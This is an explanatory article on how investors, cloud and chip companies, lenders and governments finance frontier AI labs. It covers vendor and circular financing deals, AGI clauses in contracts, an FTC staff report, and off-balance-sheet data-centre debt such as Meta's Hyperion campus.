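# The AGI-industrial complex: how investors, cloud companies and governments organise frontier AI development

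## What is the AGI-industrial complex, and why did it form?

Critics use the term "AGI-industrial complex" for the companies, investors and governments that together fund, supply and protect the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ and some commercial contracts include their own. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their greatest need is compute, the industry's word for the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. They have to order it years before they know what their products will earn, and few companies could do that on their own.

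The term has no settled definition, but the people who use it share a suspicion that the investors, companies and governments involved now depend on one another so heavily that none of them has much reason to slow AI development or examine its risks closely. Evidence about how these institutions behave can support or weaken that suspicion.

### From Eisenhower to AGI

The phrase "AGI-industrial complex" is modelled on "military-industrial complex", which Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, used in his televised *Farewell Address* (1961), three days before his presidency ended. He said the combination of a large standing military and a large permanent arms industry was new in American life. He thought the country needed both but worried about their combined political power, and he asked citizens to guard against the complex's "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". The words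 "or unsought" cover influence that nobody plotted to gain. An officer who wants better aircraft, a firm that builds them and a town that depends on the factory can each act honestly and still together push spending beyond what defence requires. Eisenhower also warned, in a less quoted passage, that public policy could become the captive of a scientific and technological elite.

Joe Biden recalled Eisenhower in his own farewell address on 15 January 2025, which *Policy Magazine* printed as *'I Want to Warn the Country'*, and spoke of the possible rise of a "tech-industrial complex". The German broadcaster DW took the remark to be aimed at Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who had backed Donald Trump. Much of the passage dealt with misinformation and the weakness of the press, so it is at best a loose precursor to claims about how AI companies raise money.

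Kevin Frazier, who works on AI and law, had already applied the warning to Biden's own administration. In *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, Frazier (2024) attacked the National Security Memorandum on AI, which committed the federal government to helping private companies get the resources and talent for frontier models, and to buying AI faster. Frazier argued that training a leading model was so expensive, with the cost growing perhaps 2.4-fold a year, that only a few companies could offer what the government wanted. Faster purchasing would favour those companies, and relying on so few suppliers would make the government vulnerable to their problems. Frazier's example was Boeing, whose difficulties had left Congress considering what to do if one of the Defense Department's largest contractors went bankrupt.

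The "AGI" in "AGI-industrial complex" adds a different complaint, that the promise of AGI is used for political ends. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the prospect of imminent AGI tilts many of the debates about AI's effects on society. If people expect AGI soon and expect large enough benefits from it, a strained power grid or a delayed safety rule can seem acceptable. Six days after Biden's speech, Trump announced a large investment in AI infrastructure together with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank. Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), an essay that argues against the whole idea of AGI, opens with those words.

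### Who takes part

Behind the label stand seven kinds of party. Most of them both give and take.

| Party | Examples | What it supplies | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | AI models; very large orders for compute | Money, chips, data-centre capacity, political backing |
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | The processors that train and run models; sometimes finance for the buyer | Orders years ahead |
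| Hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google), Meta | Computing for rent; investment in labs; a route to business customers | Rent, shares in labs, models to use and resell |
| Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips | CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda | More computing for rent | Long contracts that they can borrow against |
| Lenders | Banks, bond investors, and private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers) | Debt for buildings and chips | Interest, and claims on the assets or the rent |
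| Investment funds | Venture capital firms, SoftBank, sovereign wealth funds (which states own) | Capital that can absorb years of losses | Shares that would gain enormously if AGI arrived |
| Governments | The United States above all; also Gulf, European and Asian states | Contracts, permits, power connections, export licences, legal protection | Models for defence and administration, investment at home, a lead over rival states |

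The rows overlap, and much of the criticism starts from that overlap. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that one company can be infrastructure provider, model developer, investor and competitor of its own customers all at once. Google, which designs chips, runs a cloud, owns a frontier lab and has invested in Anthropic, fills all of these roles. Elon Musk's SpaceX trains models and also rents computing power to Anthropic. According to SpaceX's prospectus, cited by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

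### Why the ties formed

The simplest explanation is the size of the compute bill. The research group Epoch AI broke down spending at three developers in *Compute Accounts for the Majority of Expenses of AI Companies* (February 2026). Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which about $4.1 billion went on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for answering customers' requests, or 70% in total. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, each spent a little over $300 million in the part-years that Epoch covered, and their compute shares work out at 57% and 62%. The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings. Anthropic's are rougher because they rest on press reports of its projections near the end of the year, but the error would have to be very large for compute not to be its largest cost. As Epoch AI noted in *In both China and the US, compute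 makes up more than 50%*, these companies spent more on compute than on everything else combined, even with some of the highest salaries in technology.

Most of a lab's spending on research and development compute goes on work other than the final training runs that produce finished models, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A lab that wants to keep up needs computing capacity for this other work all the time.

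A data centre also needs nearly all of its funding before the first customer pays. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At that rate, the running costs would take about forty years to match the upfront cost. Marciniak notes that AI processors lose value fast as better generations replace them, so the upfront spending has to be recovered within a few years.

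Labs' customers often make much shorter commitments than labs make to their compute suppliers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (an S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public). Anthropic's compute contracts last from one to twenty years, and some of the capacity will only come into service between 2028 and 2031, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. By the time Anthropic updated its prospectus in November, it had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly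 revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, not quite enough to pay for the next year's compute, and the full commitment would equal about thirteen years of revenue. Some of the commitment may be less binding than the headline figure suggests, given the 90-day exit in the SpaceX agreements, but Kahn found that Anthropic owes much of the money however little its customers use. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

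OpenAI shows what happens when costs run ahead of sales in the present as well as on paper. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, figures that Dina (2026) collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* from press accounts of what the company had told its investors. An operating loss is costs minus revenue, so costs equal revenue plus loss:

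$10.0 billion + $10.9 billion = $20.9 billion

In the second quarter, OpenAI lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, so its costs were $16.8 billion, or $2.51 for every dollar it earned. That ratio later fell to about $2.09, but the loss still grew because revenue rose by $3.3 billion while costs rose by $4.1 billion.

The adjusted loss also leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, which relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay brings costs to about $23.5 billion. The same article cautions against treating an operating loss as cash spent, since the two follow different accounting rules. Still, outside money has to cover most of a gap like this one. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) that OpenAI was raising a new round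 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had completed a first part worth $11 billion. That first part is about the size of one quarter's adjusted loss.

A bank would hesitate to lend tens of billions to a young company whose customers can leave at any time. A chip maker or cloud company has more reason to invest in the same lab, because part of the money can come back as orders. A lender may feel safer if the borrower has a long contract with a lab, and safer still if a richer company backs that contract. Governments are involved because power stations and transmission lines need official approval. Each of these ties makes sense on its own as a way to handle costs that come before revenue, which is probably why so many formed so quickly.

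### What would make it a "complex"

Plenty of industries have big suppliers and bigger debts. The word "complex" claims more, and four features would help to justify it.

Labs and their suppliers would have to depend on each other financially. The labs' dependence is clear. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. The figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The suppliers' dependence is harder to measure, but a company that has built data centres for one tenant, or bought shares in its own customer, needs that customer to survive. Investors seem to price this in. Forlini noted that Broadcom's shares rose 3% on the day Anthropic's prospectus showed Broadcom to be its largest infrastructure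 partner.

Government would have to be both customer and protector. The US government buys the labs' models, and it also controls permits, export licences and other things that money alone can't secure. The memorandum that Frazier criticised combined the two roles.

For there to be an AGI-industrial complex, people would have to move between government and industry. Paul Nakasone ran the US National Security Agency until early 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. David Sacks went the other way, from venture capital to advising the Trump White House on AI. Such moves can give the state expertise it lacks, and they don't prove anything about any particular decision. But they mean that people on opposite sides of a negotiation may be former or future colleagues.

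The last feature is a shared interest in growth that outsiders can hardly check. Labs, suppliers and funds all gain when forecasts of demand go up, and the evidence for the forecasts sits mostly in private contracts. OpenAI's quarterly results reached the public through leaks, and the company declined to comment on them. Even a public filing leaves room for confusion. Within about a week, careful readers of Anthropic's prospectus and its update put the company's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, at up to $750 billion, at roughly $800 billion and at $895.4 billion. The differences come partly from the update and partly from whether one counts leases of chips and data centres. A reader could be forgiven for not knowing which number to worry about. (Revenue has a similar problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently.)

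### Rivalry and ordinary finance

People who follow these companies closely will object that they behave more like enemies than a bloc. Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI responded with new models and steep price cuts, and Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to about 47%. Anthropic also warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, could put their own need for compute first and learn about its business. It has begun leasing data centres more directly to depend on them less. The suppliers' shares give them little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". Nor does the government always protect these companies. When Anthropic refused the Trump administration's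 request to remove guardrails from its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic files for IPO*.

The labs' rivalry is real, but it answers only part of the charge. Aircraft makers also competed for contracts in 1961, and none of them had reason to want a smaller defence budget. Labs that undercut each other on price can still all want more data centres, more electricity and lighter rules. The quarrel with the Pentagon is stronger evidence against the charge, because a lab refused a powerful customer and the government was willing to hurt a leading American developer, though it also shows how much a lab stands to lose by refusing.

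The other half of the objection is that this arrangement is not unusual. Railways, power stations and telephone networks also needed enormous sums before they earned anything, and their builders also relied on long contracts and friendly governments. Marciniak adds that much of today's investment comes from profitable technology companies with large cash flows, and that the products already have paying users. Anthropic in particular does not appear to depend on new funding to survive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Its third-quarter operating loss was only $567 million. Its reported net loss was far larger, at $104 billion over nine months, but that included a $94 billion accounting charge tied to its financing agreements, which Mowshowitz attributes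 to the rising value of Anthropic's own stock. On the adjusted measure, Anthropic's margin was plus 15% in the quarter when OpenAI's was minus 109%.

Ordinary finance can go badly wrong without an industrial complex. American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002 as WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller firms failed. The fibre they laid stayed useful for decades, but today's chips may not. Marciniak worries that in a repeat, private investors would keep the gains from the good years while utilities, public authorities and local communities paid for whatever stood idle afterwards.

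Judging by the figures so far, the ties exist mostly because the industry is expensive and has to build early. This explains less well why the same few companies hold so many positions in the chain at once, and it doesn't explain how they use the influence those positions give them.

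## How do cloud and chip companies finance the labs that buy from them?

In vendor financing, a supplier lends money to a customer or buys shares in it, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Carmakers and aircraft makers have done this for generations. Critics call the AI deals circular financing because money that a cloud or chip company invests in a lab can come back as sales. How much that matters depends on the terms, and one deal from late 2025 illustrates most of them.

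### Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a partnership (Anthropic, 2025). Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. Azure would use Nvidia's chips to supply the computing.

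Anthropic issues new shares to Nvidia and Microsoft in exchange for cash that it never has to repay, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller percentage of the company. Some suppliers pay for part of their stake with credits that a lab can spend only on the supplier's own cloud. Semafor reported in 2023 that a large part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was in such credits.

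In return, the lab signs a compute commitment. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft has grown since the announcement. By the time of its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic owed Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It has to pay "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's main way out is to cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

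Once the contract is signed, Microsoft can count the promised spending in its backlog of unfulfilled orders, but it books revenue only as it delivers working capacity. The period covered by Anthropic's minimum payments started in November 2026, a year after the announcement (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Nvidia gets paid sooner because Microsoft, or a company that Microsoft rents from, has to buy the chips before anyone can use them.

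Meanwhile the lab grows, raises more money at a higher price, and the supplier's shares gain value. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, by the list of rounds in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and at $965 billion in May, of which $65 billion was new money. The May investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share and buyers at the November listing paid $83. Suppose Microsoft had put its whole $5 billion into the February round. By November the shares would have been worth roughly:

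$5 billion × ($900 billion ÷ $380 billion) × ($83.00 ÷ $58.90) ≈ $16.7 billion

(Smaller share issues in between would trim this a little.)

How much of the original $15 billion Microsoft and Nvidia have paid, and at what price, is not public. According to AllMind, the February round included only "a portion" of their money. At the listing, Nvidia bought another $10 billion of shares and Microsoft another $1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors connects Nvidia's purchase with the 2025 pledge but says the connection is its own inference. It seems unlikely that the whole $10 billion came from that pledge if part of the pledge had already been invested nine months earlier.

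Microsoft got six dollars of orders for each dollar it offered to invest, and another leading model for its Copilot products, which had relied heavily on OpenAI. Nvidia got closer ties with a lab that did much of its work on chips designed by Google and Amazon. Nvidia also has unusually high margins, keeping more than 70 cents of each sales dollar after production costs in its recent annual accounts. If half of Anthropic's $30 billion went on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would collect $15 billion and keep at least $10.5 billion before overheads. That is about what it had pledged to invest, so on these assumptions its stake in Anthropic would nearly pay for itself. Anthropic got cash, capacity and a third big cloud on which to sell its Claude models.

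If Anthropic failed, Microsoft would lose its shares, the unpaid part of the minimum and a customer for its machines. It could use the machines itself or rent them to someone else, unless demand for AI had also collapsed. Nvidia would lose its shares and future orders but keep the money for chips it had already sold. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared each supplier's yearly income under its Anthropic contract with its total revenue. That income was 2.1% of Microsoft's revenue, while the contract with Nscale, a small neocloud, was worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue. A failure would hurt suppliers like Nscale, and their lenders, far more than it would hurt Microsoft.

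### Anthropic's other suppliers

Amazon's agreement of April 2026 is similar but lasts longer. Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately, on top of $8 billion from earlier years, and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon said the extra money depended on "certain commercial milestones". According to Zinner's account of Anthropic's prospectus, the further financing is up to $15 billion, and Amazon releases it in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity, so the investment grows with the purchases.

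The contract also requires Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion through April 2036. If Anthropic spends less, it pays Amazon the difference, an arrangement called a true-up. Google's contract also has a true-up.

Amazon is the clearest case of a supplier gaining from a lab's rising valuation. It made part of its early investment through notes, which are loans that convert into a fixed number of Anthropic shares at about $3.37 each. The notes have a face value of $6.2 billion, and the shares they convert into were worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price. At the end of September, Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over the decade. These gains are mostly on paper, and the two companies value the notes differently. On the same day, Amazon put them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic put them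 at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors could only partly explain the gap by the different positions of holder and issuer.

Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares in March 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030. Anthropic can request that money if it meets conditions in certain compute contracts and reaches revenue targets, which it redacted in the public copies (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google then used an option to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing. Under the terms Zinner describes, this purchase should have cut the amount still available to about $10 billion.

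Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. It expects to spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on capacity that uses Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to be delivered from 2028 to 2031 by several providers, including Google. A funding statement published by GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, describes Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts of new TPU capacity.

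Broadcom, which helps Google make those chips, offers the purest form of vendor financing among these companies. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of the rent, about a third, with notes that are in effect IOUs. The agreement rules out any cash advance. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. At the lower rate, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years if Anthropic repaid nothing.

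Anthropic raised more money from its suppliers when it went public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed both the public offering and a separate private sale of shares. Seven suppliers put $26 billion into the private sale: Google and Nvidia $10 billion each, the chip maker AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. AMD's purchase partly fulfilled its promise, made in a July hardware contract, to invest up to $5 billion.

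### OpenAI's suppliers

Microsoft began its partnership with OpenAI in 2019 by investing $1 billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider in 2023. The companies began relaxing that exclusivity in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft promised a total of $13 billion and told shareholders that it had paid $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025. That October, OpenAI reorganised its business, which left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts.

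Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud. Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presents as what Microsoft received for giving up exclusivity. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft therefore earns from OpenAI as its cloud provider, as a shareholder and through a share of its revenue. Owning the shares can also reduce Microsoft's reported profit, because its accounting method requires it to record part of OpenAI's losses. Those losses took $3.1 billion off its profit in the quarter to September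 2025.

Amazon was waiting for that exclusivity to end. In February 2026 it said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI said it would use two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but didn't sue (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

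An announced investment can shrink considerably, as Nvidia's in OpenAI did. In September 2025 the two companies signed a non-binding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. When OpenAI announced its funding round in February 2026, Nvidia's share was $30 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that the company would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

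AMD reversed the usual arrangement by offering its customer a stake in the supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. That is about a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns the rights in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets, ending at $600. If every condition were met, the shares would be worth at least $96 billion, and AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost through dilution. The warrants are in effect a very large volume discount paid in AMD stock, which OpenAI receives in full only if AMD's share price reaches the final target.

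| Supplier and lab | Money paid | Money promised or conditional | What the lab has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $11.6 billion by September 2025 | Remainder of $13 billion | $250 billion of Azure services |
| Amazon, OpenAI | First instalment of $15 billion | $35 billion | $138 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | Timing of payments unclear | $30 billion, down from up to $100 billion | Nvidia systems, mostly through cloud providers |
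| AMD, OpenAI | None | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | Six gigawatts of chips |
| Amazon, Anthropic | $13 billion | Up to $15 billion | At least $110 billion by 2036 |
| Google, Anthropic | $20 billion in 2026, plus earlier investments | About $10 billion | At least $121.3 billion by 2033, plus later TPU capacity |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | $1 billion at the listing, plus an unknown earlier sum | Unclear | At least $47.2 billion by 2033 |
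| Nvidia, Anthropic | $10 billion at the listing, plus an unknown earlier sum | Unclear | Nvidia systems through Azure and others |
| Broadcom, Anthropic | None in cash | Up to $42 billion of postponed rent | $125.2 billion of rent over five years |

The purchase figures need as much care as the investment figures because some commitments are easier to cancel than others. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX run to "up to" $120.5 billion, but the 90-day exit becomes available once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft (by the early November count, when Microsoft's part stood at $44.9 billion) is much firmer. Except for the undelivered Microsoft blocks, Anthropic can end each of those three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. OpenAI's commitments are harder to judge. AIStockWire's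 *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts for OpenAI, most of it with no published cancellation terms.

### Clauses about AGI and stock listings

Until 2026, much of Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI depended on the term AGI, which has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

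This arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, to free itself from an expensive partner, and gave Microsoft a reason to dispute any declaration, however capable the technology. The October 2025 contract reduced the problem by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify OpenAI's claim. Verification would have ended the revenue payments and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's interface for software developers. Microsoft's licence to models and products would have lasted until 2032 either way, and the contract extended it to models built after AGI.

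In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they made the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft read the change the same way. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* describes the new terms as based on dates and caps instead. Under the published terms, no board or panel can end the payments by finding that AGI has arrived. The companies released only a summary of the contract, so a panel could still have some smaller role.

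The Information reported in February 2026 that the later $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching AGI. The companies mentioned only "certain conditions" in their announcement, and they haven't disclosed who would judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI. By mid-November, OpenAI had not publicly filed to list its shares. If the report was right and the terms haven't changed, Amazon probably still has most of the money it said it would invest.

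Listing clauses at least depend on an event that anyone can observe. Anthropic's stock market listing triggered several of them. Google's option to buy $10 billion of shares became exercisable, some of Amazon's notes converted into shares, and Amazon will now receive shares in return for its future financing. Most of Amazon's notes could not convert immediately because its stake is capped, but they will convert as the cap allows.

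### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined earlier contracts of this kind. In January 2024 it used its legal powers to demand documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google.

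The staff found that, in addition to shares, some cloud companies had received rights to a portion of the lab's revenue. The cloud companies also held, in varying combinations, rights to be consulted on or to influence certain decisions, and exclusivity terms that limited where a lab could buy computing or sell its models. The contracts required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Each side got access to things that competitors lacked: discounted computing for the labs, and models and sensitive technical and business information for the cloud companies.

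The staff named three possible harms. The deals could make computing and engineering talent harder for other developers to get, raise a lab's cost of switching clouds, and give the cloud companies information that their rivals could not get. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and much of the report describes what could happen rather than what had happened.

Exclusivity has weakened a great deal since then. OpenAI can sell through Amazon, and Claude is available on all three of the largest clouds. But required spending has grown. In the contracts the staff studied, labs had to spend much of an investor's money with that investor. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon are now more than eight times Amazon's $13 billion investment. A lab that uses several clouds can bargain among them for its next contract, but it can't easily leave its current ones.

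### Do circular deals inflate demand?

Critics say that suppliers are partly buying their own products. When a lab signs a contract, the cloud company's backlog rises, its share price may rise with it, and the lab's valuation rises because it has secured computing. Other companies see the orders and build more. All of this can happen without an outside customer paying for anything. The worry is more serious when a few labs make up much of a supplier's backlog. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of commitments to Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which Amazon has invested in. Amazon's whole cloud backlog was about $578 billion at the end of September, so the two labs account for about 43% of it if it includes all of those commitments.

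Vendor financing is common, as defenders of these deals say, but that is little evidence that it is safe. In the late 1990s the equipment maker Lucent lent young telephone companies money to buy its products. One of them, Winstar, had a financing agreement with Lucent worth up to $2 billion and went bankrupt in 2001. Like the labs, these telephone companies had real customers, but far too few. Today the cloud companies mostly invest by buying shares, which can't push a lab into default as a loan can. Broadcom's rent notes are closer to Lucent's loans.

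The better reply is that people outside the circle are paying. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion. Compute and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, by Zinner's account, and $9.86 billion in the third quarter, by Sean's. Together that is nearly $19 billion, so customers paid about $1.75 for every dollar Anthropic spent on computing. In the first half of 2025, compute had cost about twice revenue. Some of the revenue does come from inside the circle, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's customers. But most of it comes from business customers who pay by use, and those three seem unlikely to account for the bulk of it. Outside investors also bought about $93.5 billion of shares at the listing, at the same $83 that the suppliers paid, which is some evidence against the idea that the suppliers had set the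 valuation among themselves.

OpenAI's figures offer more support for the critics' argument. In the third quarter of 2026, its costs were still more than twice its revenue, so it depended on investors for much of its spending. Two of those investors, Microsoft and Amazon, also sell it computing power.

Even Anthropic's current sales support only its current bills. At the end of June, its customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, Kahn reported. By November, the minimum payments it had committed to make to Google, Amazon and Microsoft totalled more than 25 times that amount. The later payments depend on forecast demand, and the suppliers who will collect them also own shares in Anthropic that rise when investors believe the forecast.

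Some of this financing would also be harder to get in a slump. Google can defer money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, and Amazon's money arrives only with new capacity. If customers cut back, Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments but be less able to make them, and its suppliers' stakes in the company would lose value at the same time.

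## Who bears the debt behind the data centres?

Cloud and chip companies can pay for shares in a lab out of their profits, but data centres increasingly depend on borrowed money. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project. The debt then stays off the balance sheet of the company that wanted the data centre. How much of the risk that company still bears depends on the lease and on who has promised to pay if the lease ends early.

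### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta is building a campus called Hyperion in Louisiana, with an initial two gigawatts of AI computing. In October 2025 it put the project into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). That sum covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl put in around $7 billion in cash, Verdict reported, and Meta received a one-time $3 billion payment from the venture.

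Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus when it is finished. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling bonds to PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, and a few other investors. The venture has no other business, so the rent has to cover the bond payments, and the bond investors are judging whether Meta will pay it.

Their difficulty is that Meta can leave early. Its leases run for four years, with options to extend, whereas leases on data centres of this size usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow. To compensate, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover a shortfall if the campus is worth too little when a lease ends. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. Meta would make a single cash payment, up to a cap, based on the campus's value at the time and only if certain conditions were met.

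With that promise attached, the bonds received an A+ rating, one notch below Meta's own at the time. They still yielded 6.58%, so each $10 billion borrowed costs $658 million a year in interest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

The short lease gives Meta room to change its plans and reduces the liability it reports. Under US rules, a company doesn't record a lease as a liability until it can use the property. It then includes rent only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay, and a residual value guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. Four years of rent plus a guarantee that may never come due therefore adds much less to reported liabilities than a twenty-year lease, although it can give lenders similar assurance of repayment.

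### If the tenant leaves

If Meta leaves after the first lease and the $27 billion campus is then worth half what it cost, someone has to bear a loss of $13.5 billion.

To keep the sums simple, treat the venture as a single company that still owes $24 billion. (At Hyperion the borrowing is on Blue Owl's side.) The owners then have $3 billion of their own money at stake, which they lose first. Selling the campus brings in $13.5 billion, so the lenders are short by:

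$24 billion − $13.5 billion = $10.5 billion

Suppose also that the guarantee covers this shortfall up to its cap. The size of the debt and the two caps below are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on the cap.

| Who loses, in billions of dollars | No guarantee | Cap of $6 billion | Cap of $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl's funds, as 80% owner | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Meta, as 20% owner | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
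| Meta, as guarantor | 0 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Lenders | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Total | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Meta owns a fifth of the campus but bears 82% of the loss under the higher cap, so it keeps most of the risk even though the debt is not on its books. Under the lower cap, Meta bears about half the loss, and the bondholders lose nearly a fifth of what they lent.

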